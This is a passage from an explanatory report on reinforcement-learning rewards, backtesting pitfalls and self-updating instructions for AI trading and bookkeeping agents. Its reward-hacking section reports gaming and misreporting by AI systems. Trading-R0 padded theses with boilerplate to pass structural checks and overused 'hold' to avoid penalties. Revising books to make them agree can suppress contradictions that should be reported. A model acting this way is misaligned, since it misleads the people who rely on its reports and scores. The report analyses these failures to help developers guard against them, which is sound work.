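| Reinforcement learning only | 3.3 | 4.0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Trading-R1 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 5.0 |

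Trading-R1 had the highest return of all the models on three assets and the second highest on the other three. Its Sharpe ratio was weaker on Meta, at 0.86 against GPT-4.1's 1.59. The full training sequence beat both partial versions on every asset, which is some evidence that the two kinds of training complement each other. One of the teachers, o4-mini, lost money on all six assets, so Trading-R1's profitable judgement more likely came from the market labels than from that teacher.

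These returns are weak evidence of how the model would trade. The training data excluded the test months but included the months before and after them, and Xiao and colleagues did not compare the returns with those from holding the shares. They recommend the model for research support and advise against using it where the stakes are high.

### FLAG-Trader and PPO

Trading-R1 writes thousands of words before each decision, and its reward for one day doesn't depend on what it already owns. FLAG-Trader, which Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2025) built from a language model with only 135 million parameters, writes no thesis for a supervisor to read, and its reward does depend on its holdings. It takes as input a text description of recent prices, its cash and its holdings. The lower layers of the language model stay frozen while the upper layers are trained. A small network on top, the policy head,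 turns the model's output into probabilities for three actions: sell everything, hold, or buy with all available cash.

The reward is the daily change in the Sharpe ratio, calculated from the start of trading:

rₜ = SRₜ − SRₜ₋₁

If the ratio goes from 0.50 to 0.56 to 0.53, the rewards are 0.06 and −0.03. Their sum is the total change, 0.03, so training on these rewards is close to training on the final Sharpe ratio. (The usual discount on later rewards gives early changes somewhat more weight.)

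The training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A second small network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation. PPO makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than expected and less likely if it leads to less. PPO also limits each update, since a large change based on a few noisy days could ruin a policy that worked. With a limit of 20%, raising an action's probability from 30% to above 36% brings no further gain in the training objective. GRPO, which is derived from PPO, keeps this limit but replaces the critic's estimate with the group's average reward.

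FLAG-Trader returned more than buying and holding on each of five shares between October 2020 and May 2021, and on Bitcoin in 2023. The margin ranged from one percentage point for Honeywell to 24 for Bitcoin. Its maximum drawdown was larger than the asset's own in three cases, the same in two and smaller in one. This might be expected, because the reward has no term for drawdown, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their training includes no explicit risk constraints. The worst case was the share UVV, with a drawdown of 35% for the agent against 15% for holding. But the results reported for UVV may contain an error. They also give volatility of 68% for the agent and 29% for the share, and an agent that is either fully invested or in cash cannot be much more volatile than what it buys.

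### A ledger as the reward

An agent that does bookkeeping can often get its reward within seconds from a program that checks the answer. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model to read receipts. The reward is the average score over 19 fields, such as the date or the tax. The model loses half a point for inventing a value, gets nothing for missing a value that is there, and gets only a little for correctly leaving a field blank. If each correct blank earned a full point instead, a model could score 12 out of 19 by returning an empty form for a receipt that fills only 7 fields.

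Reconciliation, or making the books match the invoices and bank statements behind them, requires a longer chain of correct steps. *Skill2Env* (2026) includes a practice task in which an agent checks a consultancy's quarterly bills against the contract, travel receipts, tax rules and payments ledger. The task's files also include papers from an older job, which the agent should leave out.

For the wholesaler's $4,180 packaging invoice, the agent might add $3,800 to packaging stock, $380 to freight costs and $4,180 to the amount owed to suppliers. If the reward depends only on whether debits equal credits, the agent earns it for any balanced entry, including one that wrongly records the invoice as $4,180 of office furniture. A better reward compares the resulting balance sheet with a known correct one.

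*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that makes this comparison using 710 cases, each a bundle of artificial business documents. In the solvable cases, a program replays the model's entries through a ledger and compares the result with the right answer to the cent. The best of the six models tested, all since overtaken, reported a fully correct balance sheet in 46% of cases. DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the right balance sheet in 47% of cases, but the model added them up correctly in only 7%. Replaying the entries therefore separates bookkeeping mistakes from arithmetic mistakes, and an ordinary program can do the arithmetic for the agent.

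If an agent records an invoice under the wrong supplier's name, the balance sheet still shows the correct total owed to suppliers, but the company may pay the wrong firm. In one test, Tumpati and colleagues found that 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. A reward based only on the balance sheet would not penalize these errors, so it should also depend on whether the agent cites the right documents.

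About a third of the cases contain a deliberate contradiction, such as an invoice whose total doesn't match its lines, and the right response is to report it and leave the books unchanged. The researchers also told models where their reported balance sheets differed from the ones their entries implied, and gave them one chance to revise. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points across three model families, but smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at identifying contradictions. The experiment involved no training, but it suggests that rewarding an agent for books that agree could teach it to make them agree even when it should report a contradiction.

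### Formulas for profit and risk

A trading reward has no answer key, so the developer has to write the trade-off between profit and risk into a formula. Profit after costs is the simplest choice. Go, Deb and Banerjee (2026), in *Plan Before You Trade*, define it as

rₜ = (Uₜ − δₜ) × gₜ − Uₜ

where Uₜ is the portfolio's value before trading, δₜ is the trading cost and gₜ is the growth factor of the chosen portfolio over the next day. Their rule charges 0.2% for moving everything from cash to shares. An agent that does so with $100,000 pays $200. If the shares then rise 1%, it has $99,800 × 1.01, or $100,798, and the reward is $798.

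A risk-adjusted reward subtracts something for uncertainty:

J = μ − λ × √(average of min(R − μ, 0)²)

Here R is the return, μ is its average and λ is the weight on risk. The square root measures only the shortfalls below the average, so an unusually good month costs nothing. A third formula penalises drawdown directly:

J = G − λ × max(1 − Vₜ/Pₜ)

where G is the total return, Vₜ is the portfolio's value and Pₜ is its highest value so far. The penalty depends on the worst moment of the whole period, which makes it hard for training to tell which trade was to blame. Developers can spread it out by charging the agent on each day that the drawdown reaches a new maximum.

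Go and colleagues trained their agents on profit alone and applied the shortfall formula only during use, when the policies adjusted to price forecasts. For a PPO agent trading Dow Jones shares, this raised the average yearly return from 13.4% to 23.6%, but the maximum drawdown also rose, from 9.9% to 12.4%. The formula penalised shortfalls in forecast returns rather than actual losses.

### Two strategies and reward hacking

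Suppose an agent can learn either of two strategies. Strategy A earns 1% a month on average, with a standard deviation of 3%. Strategy B earns 2% in 59 months out of 60 and loses 60% in the remaining month. Selling insurance against market crashes has a similar pattern of steady premiums and a rare, very large claim.

B's average is (59 × 2% − 60%)/60, or about 0.97% a month, almost the same as A's. But for an investor who stays in, B is much worse. Over five years with one crash, B turns $100,000 into about $129,000, while A would typically reach about $177,000. The 60% loss applies to all the gains made before it, and a portfolio that has lost 60% needs to gain 150% to recover.

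Suppose the agent trains on three years of data. If the crash is equally likely in every month, the chance that it occurs in none of the 36 months is (59/60)³⁶, or about 55%. The table shows how the three formulas would score a three-year window without the crash. It assumes that the weight λ is 0.1 for shortfalls and 1 for drawdown, and that A's returns are symmetric around their average, with a maximum drawdown of 8%.

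| Reward | A | B, no crash | B, one crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 1.00% | 2.00% | 0.28% |
| Average minus shortfall penalty | 0.79% | 2.00% | −0.73% |
| Total return minus maximum drawdown | 33% | 104% | −80% |

Without a crash, B scores higher than A on every formula. It has never had a losing month, so both penalties are zero, and its Sharpe ratio is infinite because the standard deviation is zero. Making the penalties ten times larger would lower only A's score.

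Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to stand for. Here, the developer wanted savings to grow without a ruinous loss, and used three-year performance as a stand-in. An agent that learns B gets an excellent score by taking a risk that the score cannot reflect, and it need not intend to deceive anyone to do so.

Training makes this error more likely because it compares many policies and keeps the ones that score best. It would be just bad luck with the data if the developer had picked B at random and tested it once. If five strategies like B have independent crashes, there is a 98% chance that at least one gets through the window without a crash, and training will select that one. The more policies training compares, the more likely it is to select one whose risk happens to be missing from the data.

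Xiao and colleagues found a different kind of reward hacking in Trading-R0, the predecessor of Trading-R1. They had combined strict scores for structure with a score for market results, and the model learned to write short, repetitive theses padded with boilerplate to pass the structural checks. Some had tidy headers and balanced sections but nonsensical analysis, or none. In response, they trained Trading-R1 in separate rounds and loosened the structural rules. Reading a few of the theses was enough to reveal this problem, whereas B's record looks excellent until the crash.

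### Remedies and what they miss

More data could remedy B, but the training window would have to cover about 15 years to have a 95% chance of including at least one crash. Markets change a good deal in that time, and many shares, cryptocurrencies and products lack that much history.

A developer can instead add stress scenarios, such as a month in which shares fall by 40% and nobody will buy the riskiest bonds. If one of them triggers B's loss, the agent can learn from a loss that was missing from the real data. But someone has to think of the right scenario and decide how often it occurs. If the crash comes once in 60 months, B's average return is only slightly below A's, so an agent that maximises average profit would barely prefer A. If it comes every year, the agent may learn to stay in cash. The agent may also learn to avoid losses in the listed scenarios while taking similar, unlisted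 risks.

Penalties for volatility and drawdown work well against frequent risks, such as holding too much of one volatile share. As the table shows, they do nothing about a loss that never occurs in training. If the penalty is large, the agent can also avoid it easily by trading as little as possible. Trading-R0 did a version of this, and Xiao and colleagues had to penalise it for answering "hold" on days when the market moved enough to justify a trade.

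A hard limit on positions reduces the loss even if the agent has never seen B crash. If the agent may put no more than 10% of the portfolio into any one strategy, B's crash costs 6% of the portfolio. The limit fails if the agent divides the portfolio among ten strategies that look different but crash together, which would cost the full 60%. Limits based on measured risk are weaker still, because B's measured risk is zero. Since B appears to be the best investment available, training will push the agent to hold as much of it as the limit allows. A position limit also doesn't stop the agent from profiting from illegal conduct, such as placing orders to mislead other traders.

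For a small trading agent, I'd — 

on balance — start with position limits, then use stress scenarios to look for holdings that would fall together.

### Tools, data and permissions

A limit on the agent works best in software outside the model, where training can't change it. Developers add it when they connect the agent to its tools. Trading-R1, for example, only produces a word such as "buy". Other software has to turn that word into an order for a certain number of shares, and it can block any order that would break a limit.

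Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review several systems with such checks in *Agentic Quantitative Trading*. One of them, AgenticAITA, requires each stage to return its output in a fixed format, and a program with fixed rules blocks unsafe orders. Another, SAE, caps the total amount at risk, imposes waiting periods between trades, restricts where the agent may trade and limits slippage, the gap between the expected price and the price obtained. The checks can also block useful orders. If an agent buys one share and sells another to offset the risk, blocking only the sale leaves it exposed to that risk. Including the same limits in the training environment therefore helps the agent learn to plan around them.

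Bookkeeping agents need access to current rules as well as the accounts. *AccountAgent* (2026) describes an accounting system that looks up the relevant standards and tax policy and adds them to the model's input, because rules memorised in training go out of date. The system restricts financial data to authorised roles and logs who took each action and when. No single role can both record a transaction and approve it. The wholesaler could apply the same principle by letting its agent prepare the packaging firm's payment but allowing only the clerk to release it.

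Connections of this kind are less mature in trading. Hua and colleagues found that most agent systems focus on finding trading signals and few combine this with portfolio construction, execution and risk control. Most of the evidence on execution comes from backtests, replays of past data or dry runs, and little comes from tests against live prices and costs.

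## What tests before deployment can show

The case for deploying a trading agent usually starts with a good backtest. Suppose that the agent with the $100,000 portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 on last year's prices. To conclude that it is ready for real money, its owner has to accept four premises:

1. The agent had no information from after each simulated date.
2. The result includes the full cost of trading.
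3. The market after deployment will resemble the market in the test.
4. The test was long enough to separate skill from luck.

If any of the four fails, the ratio of 1.5 is a poor guide to the future. Even if all of them hold, they support only the claim that the agent will probably make money at an acceptable risk. A backtest adds up profits without checking whether they were made legally, so a safe deployment needs other evidence.

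### What the agent could already know

Look-ahead leakage occurs when a backtest uses information that was not available at the simulated time. Its simplest cause is a careless timestamp. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a rule that buys a share for a day after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. When the software matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% a trade on data from 2026. When it released each headline at its publication time and traded at the next opening, the rule lost 0.07% a trade. Most of the difference came from 178 headlines published after the market had closed, which the first version had traded on at closing prices set before the headlines appeared.

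Checks for such errors can fail too. Wang's software replaces everything after a chosen day with random prices and headlines, then checks whether the agent's earlier inputs stay the same. To test this check, Wang planted four kinds of leak. In the 2026 runs, the check missed three of the four kinds every time because the agent made no decisions on the chosen days. After Wang moved the chosen days to decision days, the check caught all 48 planted leaks.

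Correct timestamps on the test data don't stop a language model from using what it remembers about later events. Its pre-training text includes articles about what happened to companies and their shares, and training it to predict the next word in those articles rewards it for learning the outcomes. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, failed in March 2023. Suppose that, in a backtest, a model trained in 2024 receives the bank's accounts for 2022 and must decide whether to buy the shares. Every input document has the right date, but the model's parameters already reflect many reports of the failure, and telling the model to ignore later events doesn't remove that information.

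Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real moves was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, and the margin of error included zero.

To measure how much a model's knowledge of later events improves its backtest results, researchers need models that differ only in the dates of their training data. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small language models from scratch, each on text up to a different year from 2013 to 2024. The models rated 61,290 headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price, and a simulated portfolio bought the "good" shares and bet against the "bad" ones. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 3.20 when each year's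 headlines were rated by the model whose data ended the year before, and 3.65 when the 2024 model rated all of them.

The models share one architecture and had about the same amount of training data, so the difference of 0.45 is a reasonable estimate of the leakage. Leakage may be greater in the much larger models that current agents use. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) weakened the influence of remembered outcomes while their models were producing answers. For the most affected model, backtest returns on years covered by its training data fell by an average of 67.1%. Returns in 2025, after the training data ended, changed little for the three larger models. But a model doesn't always use what it remembers, so no standard discount will correct every backtest. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts for 2022, for example, were no better when Wang revealed the companies' names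 than when they were hidden.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that all the available remedies are partial. Hiding names and dates leaves subtler clues. Training a leak-free model is expensive and produces a different model from the one the firm wants to deploy. Testing only on dates after the training data ended removes the leak but leaves a short test period. Yun's test of GPT-2 meets this condition because the model is older than the test period. Trading-R1's test may not, because its base model came out in 2025, after the test period.

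### Costs and procedure

Xia and colleagues checked what researchers reported after testing 80 trading systems in closed loop, meaning that the system's own decisions led to trades in a backtest, a simulation or a live market. Three of the items they counted are basic safeguards.

In a time-consistent split, the developer trains the agent on earlier dates and tests it on later ones. If the developer shuffles the days instead, the agent may train on Tuesday and Thursday and be tested on Wednesday, when its training data already gives a good indication of where the price is going.

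Explicit transaction costs are stated deductions for expenses such as fees, the spread and market impact, and they can change a result substantially. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reproduction of the TradingAgents system on five shares over one year, in which the Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after them.

Survivorship bias comes from testing only on companies that are still successful today. Testers can avoid it by using the list of shares as it stood on the simulated date, including those that later failed. Wang's benchmark consists of 56 companies that are large now. Holding equal amounts of them would have returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for an S&P 500 tracker fund. But nobody could have drawn up that list in January 2020.

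Xia and colleagues assembled the 80 studies in two searches, with very different results.

| Reported safeguard | First search (19 studies) | Second search (61 studies) | All 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent split | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| Explicit transaction costs | 1 | 46 | 47 |
| Control for survivorship bias | 1 | 47 | 48 |

The researchers warn against reading this apparently rapid progress as a trend, because they searched different sources each time and checked their coding of the first group more thoroughly.

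Reporting a safeguard is also much easier than applying it fully. Xu and colleagues applied stricter criteria to 18 studies, which they chose by hand, so their results are not rates for the whole field. The criteria for backtests applied to 14 of the studies. None of these fully documented its timing, choice of assets or costs, and half disclosed nothing relevant about costs. FLAG-Trader's returns beat buying and holding on every asset, but Xu and colleagues found no disclosure about its costs, the choice of shares or what the model might remember.

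A test can overstate an agent's performance even if it deducts fees. Many studies assume that every order fills completely at the observed closing price, according to *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026). This assumption inflates results far more for an agent that trades every hour than for one that trades once a month, so a more realistic test may change which agent ranks first.

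### Markets that change

Wang ran six language models through three markets: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising one of 2026. At the peak in February 2020, the agents had an average of 69% of their money in shares. They had 14% at the low in March and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound, because they had sold near the bottom and bought back late. A test on 2026 alone could easily have missed this weakness.

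Part of any return comes from bets that suit one year and not another. Wang separated the effect of market movements and investment styles, such as favouring fast-growing companies, from the remainder, which analysts call alpha and treat as a measure of skill. Market and style bets made up 78% of the typical run's result, and none of the 91 runs had an alpha significantly different from zero. In 2022 the agents benefited from holding few shares in fast-growing companies, because those shares fell heavily, but the same preference earned them little in 2026.

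*AI cannot pick stocks*, a post on the blog klementoninvesting, reports a similar result from a test on Chinese shares. Five of ten models beat the index between the start of 2024 and April 2026, and the best returned 85.3%, compared with 36.9% for the index. After the researchers removed market and style effects, only one model had a positive alpha, of 0.2%.

The ranking of trading methods can also reverse within months. *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) backtested 32 methods on cryptocurrency prices from 2025. Of the 24 that used machine learning to predict prices, 23 made money, while the eight that used reinforcement learning or language models all lost money. The researchers then ran the leading methods of each type with simulated money from 4 June to 21 September 2026. The median return of the eight price predictors they ran fell from 36.0% in the backtest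 to −9.8%, while that of the six reinforcement-learning and language-model methods rose from −29.9% to 13.2%.

The market had changed, with Bitcoin down 7.6% in 2025 and up 30.4% in the later period. The researchers had also picked the eight predictors for their high scores, some of which were probably due partly to luck and would have fallen even in an unchanged market.

### How long a test has to be

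Let μ be the true average of an agent's yearly return above the risk-free rate and σ its standard deviation, so that the true Sharpe ratio is μ/σ. Over T years, the measured average has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of σ/√T. Dividing by σ gives the standard error of the Sharpe ratio:

standard error ≈ 1/√T

The standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is 1 after one year of results and √12, or about 3.5, after one month. An agent with no skill therefore has about a one-in-five chance of showing an annualized Sharpe ratio of 3 or more after a month.

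A test must last at least four years to distinguish a true ratio of 1 from a ratio of 0 at two standard errors, because 2/√T must be no larger than 1. A four-year test would still miss half of the agents whose true ratio is 1, because their measured ratios fall below 1 as often as above it. Detecting 80% of them would take about eight years.

The calculation assumes that returns in different periods are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, and that σ is known. Daily returns give a close estimate of σ, but they don't shorten the test, because the error in the average return depends on the number of years. If gains tend to follow gains, the real error is larger than the calculated one. The formula also fails for a strategy with rare, huge losses, such as strategy B in the previous section.

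The formula works quite well for ordinary strategies. Wang estimated the uncertainty by resampling the returns of runs that lasted about a year. The typical 95% interval for the Sharpe ratio was 3.9 wide, which matches the formula's result of 2 × 1.96 × 1, or about 3.9.

Trying many versions makes the problem worse. Xu and colleagues give the example of a developer who tries four prompts with three memory settings, for a total of 12 versions. If all 12 are worthless and their results are independent, the best will still have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.6 on average after a year. Similar versions tend to have similar results, which reduces the effect. The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for selection by raising the threshold as the number of trials grows, but Xu and colleagues found no study in their sample that applied it or a comparable correction. The developers of FinMem, a trading agent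 with a layered memory, chose its risk setting based on its returns in the test period itself.

Language models also give different answers from run to run. In Wang's tests, two runs that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in 2026 were 8.7 points apart. A developer can average out this variation by repeating the test, but ten runs over the same year still cover only one year of market history.

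The need for unseen data makes long tests almost impossible. The training data of Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the models in Wang's study, ended in June 2026, and the last test period ended on 11 November. That left at most about five months of unseen data, which gives a standard error of more than 1.5. The firm would almost certainly replace the model before four years had passed. Few researchers test for even one year. Xu and colleagues could work out the longest continuous test in ten studies that used real prices, and in eight of them it lasted less than a year.

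Paying invoices is much easier to test than trading. If an agent makes mistakes on 1% of invoices, testing it on 1,000 invoices estimates that rate with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Most invoices are separate events, whereas 1,000 trades in one month may all depend on the same rise in the market.

### Paper trading, live benchmarks and real money

In paper trading, the agent trades at live prices with simulated money. A live benchmark ranks several agents on the same new data, with simulated or real money. In both, the outcome can't be in the model's training data because it hasn't happened yet. A small real-money trial also shows what happens to real orders.

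Yu and colleagues provide the best comparison because they ran the same four methods in all three ways over the same four weeks, from 24 August to 21 September 2026. The table shows percentage returns. Qwen is a language model, and the other three methods predict prices.

| Method | Backtest | Paper trading | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −2.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| TRA | −9.2 | −10.8 | −14.7 |
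| XGBoost | −3.6 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| Qwen | 6.2 | 10.1 | 3.7 |
| Holding Bitcoin | 11.6 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Only Qwen made money in the real market, and it earned much less than holding Bitcoin. Paper trading was closer to the real results than the backtest was, though only slightly for returns. But paper trading missed most of the gap between intended and actual trade prices, which was about six times larger with real money.

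All of these trials are short. The table applies the formula to their lengths.

| Trial | Length | Standard error of yearly Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One Alpha Arena contest | 2 weeks | 5.1 |
| DX Terminal Pro | 21 days | 4.2 |
| Yu and colleagues, real money | 28 days | 3.6 |
| Yu and colleagues, paper trading | 109 days | 1.8 |

Alpha Arena is a series of public contests run by the startup Nof1. In the first, in autumn 2025, six language models each traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000. By 27 October, two had doubled their money, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*. When the contest ended in early November, their gains had fallen to 22% and 5%, and the other four models had lost between 31% and 63%.

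Eight models later traded US technology shares in four two-week contests. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, published in May 2026, reports that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable and that the models lost about a third of the money overall. Two weeks is far too short to rank the models, but the contests do show how often they trade. Under the same prompt, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. Nof1 had already found in early runs of the first contest that fees wiped out many small gains.

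Testing more agents is no substitute for testing over a longer period. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, where 3,505 agents traded their users' own cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. The record of 7.5 million calls to the model is large enough to reveal even uncommon errors. But all the agents traded the same 12 tokens in the same three weeks, so their profits provide far fewer than 3,505 independent tests of skill.

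A short trial with real money can therefore help check costs, delays and faulty orders, but it is a poor test of profitability. Paper trading followed by a small real-money trial is still worthwhile for a new trading agent, as long as nobody treats a profitable month as proof of skill.

### A bank that kept its old model

Delaying a deployment takes much less evidence than justifying one. The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank that developed a machine-learning model for its trading business and expected it to outperform the bank's existing model, which did not use AI. In tests, the new model did not consistently outperform the old one, including on stability. Its training data did not represent the data it would receive in use, and other features did not fully match the conditions of deployment. The new model was also more complex, which made it harder to assess.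 The bank postponed the deployment and kept the old model.

The case study gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was. Because the bank had a simpler model that did the same job, it needed a reason to accept the new model's extra complexity, not proof that the new model was worthless. Published results for trading agents would often look less impressive next to those of a simpler method. In Wang's 2026 test, a simple rule that follows price trends returned 19.0%, while no language model averaged more than 8.1%.

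The Board also prefers firms to set thresholds for acceptable performance before they see the results, where possible. Otherwise, a team that has spent a year on a model may be tempted to lower the standard until the model passes.

### Testing an agent that will change

All of this assumes that the agent stays the same. If an agent keeps notes, a test before deployment covers only the notes it had at the time. If it rewrites them every week, each version has one week of results, with a standard error of √52, or about 7.2. The firm could average the results across weeks, but that average would describe a series of different agents, most no longer in use.

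Running the agent's latest version on old data creates a new leak. Suppose the agent loses money on chip makers in October 2026 and writes a note to sell them whenever export rules tighten. In a backtest that includes October, the agent would have the note before the loss that prompted it. Xu and colleagues make the same point about prompts that an agent has revised using later feedback. The leak occurs even if the model's pre-training ended years before the test period.

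A developer can test the learning procedure instead. The agent starts with empty notes on an early date and updates them each day using only the simulated results so far. The score then applies to the whole process of trading and learning. This is a fairer test, but the agent will write different notes after deployment, because the notes depend on which trades it makes and how those turn out. Hua and colleagues also warn that agents that evolve this way can fit too closely to the past periods used to evaluate them.

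Xia and colleagues recommend that developers record what the agent can change and what triggers an update, keep a way to restore the previous version, and test each updated version on sealed data that the agent has never used. For models that update dynamically, the Financial Stability Board's draft calls for new tests where needed and more frequent monitoring.

However, sealed data lose their value with repeated use. Suppose an agent produces one new version a week for a year, and the firm keeps whichever version scores best on the same sealed year of prices. If all 52 versions are worthless and their results are independent, the winner's Sharpe ratio on that data will average about 2.3. Testing each version on fresh data would prevent this, but only one week of new prices becomes available between versions.

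## Learning after deployment

Tests before deployment cover only the first version of a self-learning agent. Later versions depend on the procedure that turns the agent's results into changes. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write this procedure as

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

where θ stands for all the parts of the agent that can change, τ is the record of what it observed and did on a job, r is the feedback, and f is the update procedure. The result, θ′, is the agent that starts the next job.

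For the wholesaler's payments agent, τ includes the $4,180 invoice, the search for the purchase order and the decision to hold the payment, and r is the clerk's reply. The procedure f is an instruction to write down anything worth remembering, and θ′ differs from θ by one line about freight charges. Each update builds on the one before, so a mistaken note can affect later jobs and the notes the agent writes from them.

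As with a training reward, the updates do nothing to protect what r leaves out, such as whether an action was legal.

### Four things that can change

Shao and colleagues divide θ into the model's parameters, its memory, its tools and its workflow.

A fraud model that retrains itself every night on newly confirmed fraud changes its parameters. The change is spread over millions of numbers, so nobody can read it. Memory is much easier to inspect. The freight note is one line of English that the clerk could delete.

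An agent changes its tools when it writes a program and saves it for later jobs. The payments agent might write one that matches lines on a bank statement to invoices. If the program wrongly ignores differences of less than a dollar, it will do so on every statement.

An agent's workflow is the order of its steps and the instructions that govern them. A payments agent might drop its check for duplicate invoices because the check has found none for three months.

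One update can change several of these parts. *QuantaAlpha* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for formulas to predict share returns. It proposes an idea about the market, turns it into a formula, writes the code and runs a backtest. It then revises the weakest step of a research run or combines steps from several successful runs. The researchers warn that noisy backtests can lead such a search to chance patterns. To limit this, the system checks that the idea, the formula and the code agree, and rejects formulas that are too complicated or too similar to existing ones. The system learned from past data, but a firm could run the same loop on new results.

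### A trading agent with changing instructions

*EvolveTrade* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lets a trading agent's instructions change while its model and tools stay fixed. The agent manages a portfolio of cash and shares in 15 large US companies. Every day it looks up prices, runs calculations, searches the news and decides how much of each asset to hold.

After five trading days, another language model receives the current instructions, the agent's allocations, its reasons for them and the returns that followed. It has to identify which lines of the instructions led to good or bad results and rewrite the text. The agent then uses the new version for five days. The rewriting model cannot change a short block of rules, including the list of permitted assets and a ban on using later news.

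The original instructions told the agent to calculate returns, volatility and Sharpe ratios, but not how to turn them into position sizes. By 10 September 2025, one rewritten version contained this formula:

score = Sharpe ratio + 0.5 × momentum − 0.2 × volatility − 0.8 × drawdown penalty

The software first puts most of these inputs on common scales. Each holding is then proportional to e^score, within upper and lower limits, so a share that scores one point higher gets about 2.7 times as much money. The agent put 19.5% of the portfolio into the bank JPMorgan, while an agent with the original instructions put in 6%. The next day, the first agent's portfolio gained 1.18% and the second's gained 0.67%. This is good evidence of how the instructions changed, but Kim and colleagues picked the day as an illustration, so the gains are poor evidence that the formula works.

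The table shows percentage returns for the two kinds of agent, averaged over three runs, and for buying equal amounts of the 15 shares and holding them. The researchers used GPT-5-mini for the first three months and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the other months.

| Month | Fixed instructions | Rewritten instructions | Holding the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3.30 | 5.10 | 4.11 |
| April 2025 | −4.71 | −6.60 | −2.48 |
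| September 2025 | 4.86 | 6.84 | 5.79 |
| November 2025 | −2.24 | −1.07 | 0.09 |
| February 2026 | 2.29 | 2.92 | 0.23 |
| April 2026 | 4.73 | 3.69 | 9.23 |

Rewriting the instructions raised the return in four of the six months. In January 2025 it also raised the yearly Sharpe ratio from 2.87 to 5.12, a gap of 2.25. The standard error of a single Sharpe ratio after one month is about 3.5, but that figure is too large for the gap between these two. Both agents traded the same shares on the same days, so some of their good and bad luck cancels out. If their returns have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the gap over T years is roughly

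√(2(1 − ρ)/T)

With a correlation of 0.9, the January gap is about 1.5 standard errors. The correlation would have to be about 0.95 for the gap to reach two.

Subtracting one agent's return from the other's for each month also allows for the shared luck. The six differences average 0.44 percentage points in favour of rewriting, with a standard error of 0.64. The data are therefore compatible with a useful gain, no gain or a small loss. Holding the shares returned an average of 2.8% a month, more than the agent with rewritten instructions (1.8%) or the one with fixed instructions (1.4%).

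More than half of January's advantage came from one day. On 24 January, the agent with rewritten instructions had 2.9% of its money in the chip maker Nvidia, and the other agent had 10.7%. Nvidia fell 17% on the next trading day, when the first agent's portfolio lost 0.03% and the other's lost 1.11%. The new instructions gave more weight to risk over longer periods, so the smaller holding may have reflected skill, but one fall in one share is too little evidence to tell.

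Some further results favour rewriting the instructions. Over 50 trading days from September to November 2025, rewriting returned 10.56%, against 8.88% for the fixed instructions. It also led to less trading in all six months, and in January and September it still led after a 0.1% charge on every trade. These results do not account for slippage or market impact.

In April 2025, the market fell sharply and then recovered. Kim and colleagues suggest that the agent with rewritten instructions did worse than the fixed agent because it missed part of the recovery. It held 27% in cash on average, against 17% for the fixed agent. In April 2026, when prices rose strongly, it held 40% in cash.

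### Noisy and late feedback

Kim and colleagues also varied how often the instructions changed. Across the three GPT-5-mini months, the average return was 0.16% when the instructions were rewritten daily, 0.97% every three days, 1.78% every five and 1.54% every seven. Fixed instructions averaged 1.15%, so daily rewriting did worse than no rewriting. The researchers suggest that daily updates respond to noise. Their main results use the five-day interval, which was the best of the four on the same months, so its lead may be partly luck.

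Frequent updates can do harm by leading an agent to drop a profitable trading rule. Suppose a rule's true average return is 0.05% a day, or nearly 13% a year, and its daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%. Over five trading days it earns 0.25% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2%, so it loses money in about 46% of weeks. An agent that drops a rule after a losing week would keep this one for about two weeks on average. The agent would need about two and a half years of results to cut the chance of a misleading loss to 10%.

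Waiting longer between updates reduces the noise but leaves a bad rule in place for longer. The rewriting model receives the agent's written reasons because they may help separate a bad decision from bad luck. But as with Trading-R1's theses, those reasons may not be what led to the decision.

Bookkeeping feedback is much less noisy, but it often comes late. If the payments agent pays a fraudulent copy of an invoice, the real supplier may not complain for two months. Until then, the payment looks like a success, and the agent may save a note to handle similar invoices in the same way. By the time the complaint arrives, the agent may have changed dozens of times, so the update procedure has to work out which old note caused the error.

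### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill as a system learns a new one. A fraud model that retrains on a wave of fake online shops may become worse at detecting stolen cards, even though stolen cards are as common as before.

For a single parameter that is already at its best value for the old task, the damage from a small change is approximately

increase in old loss = ½ × h × (change)²

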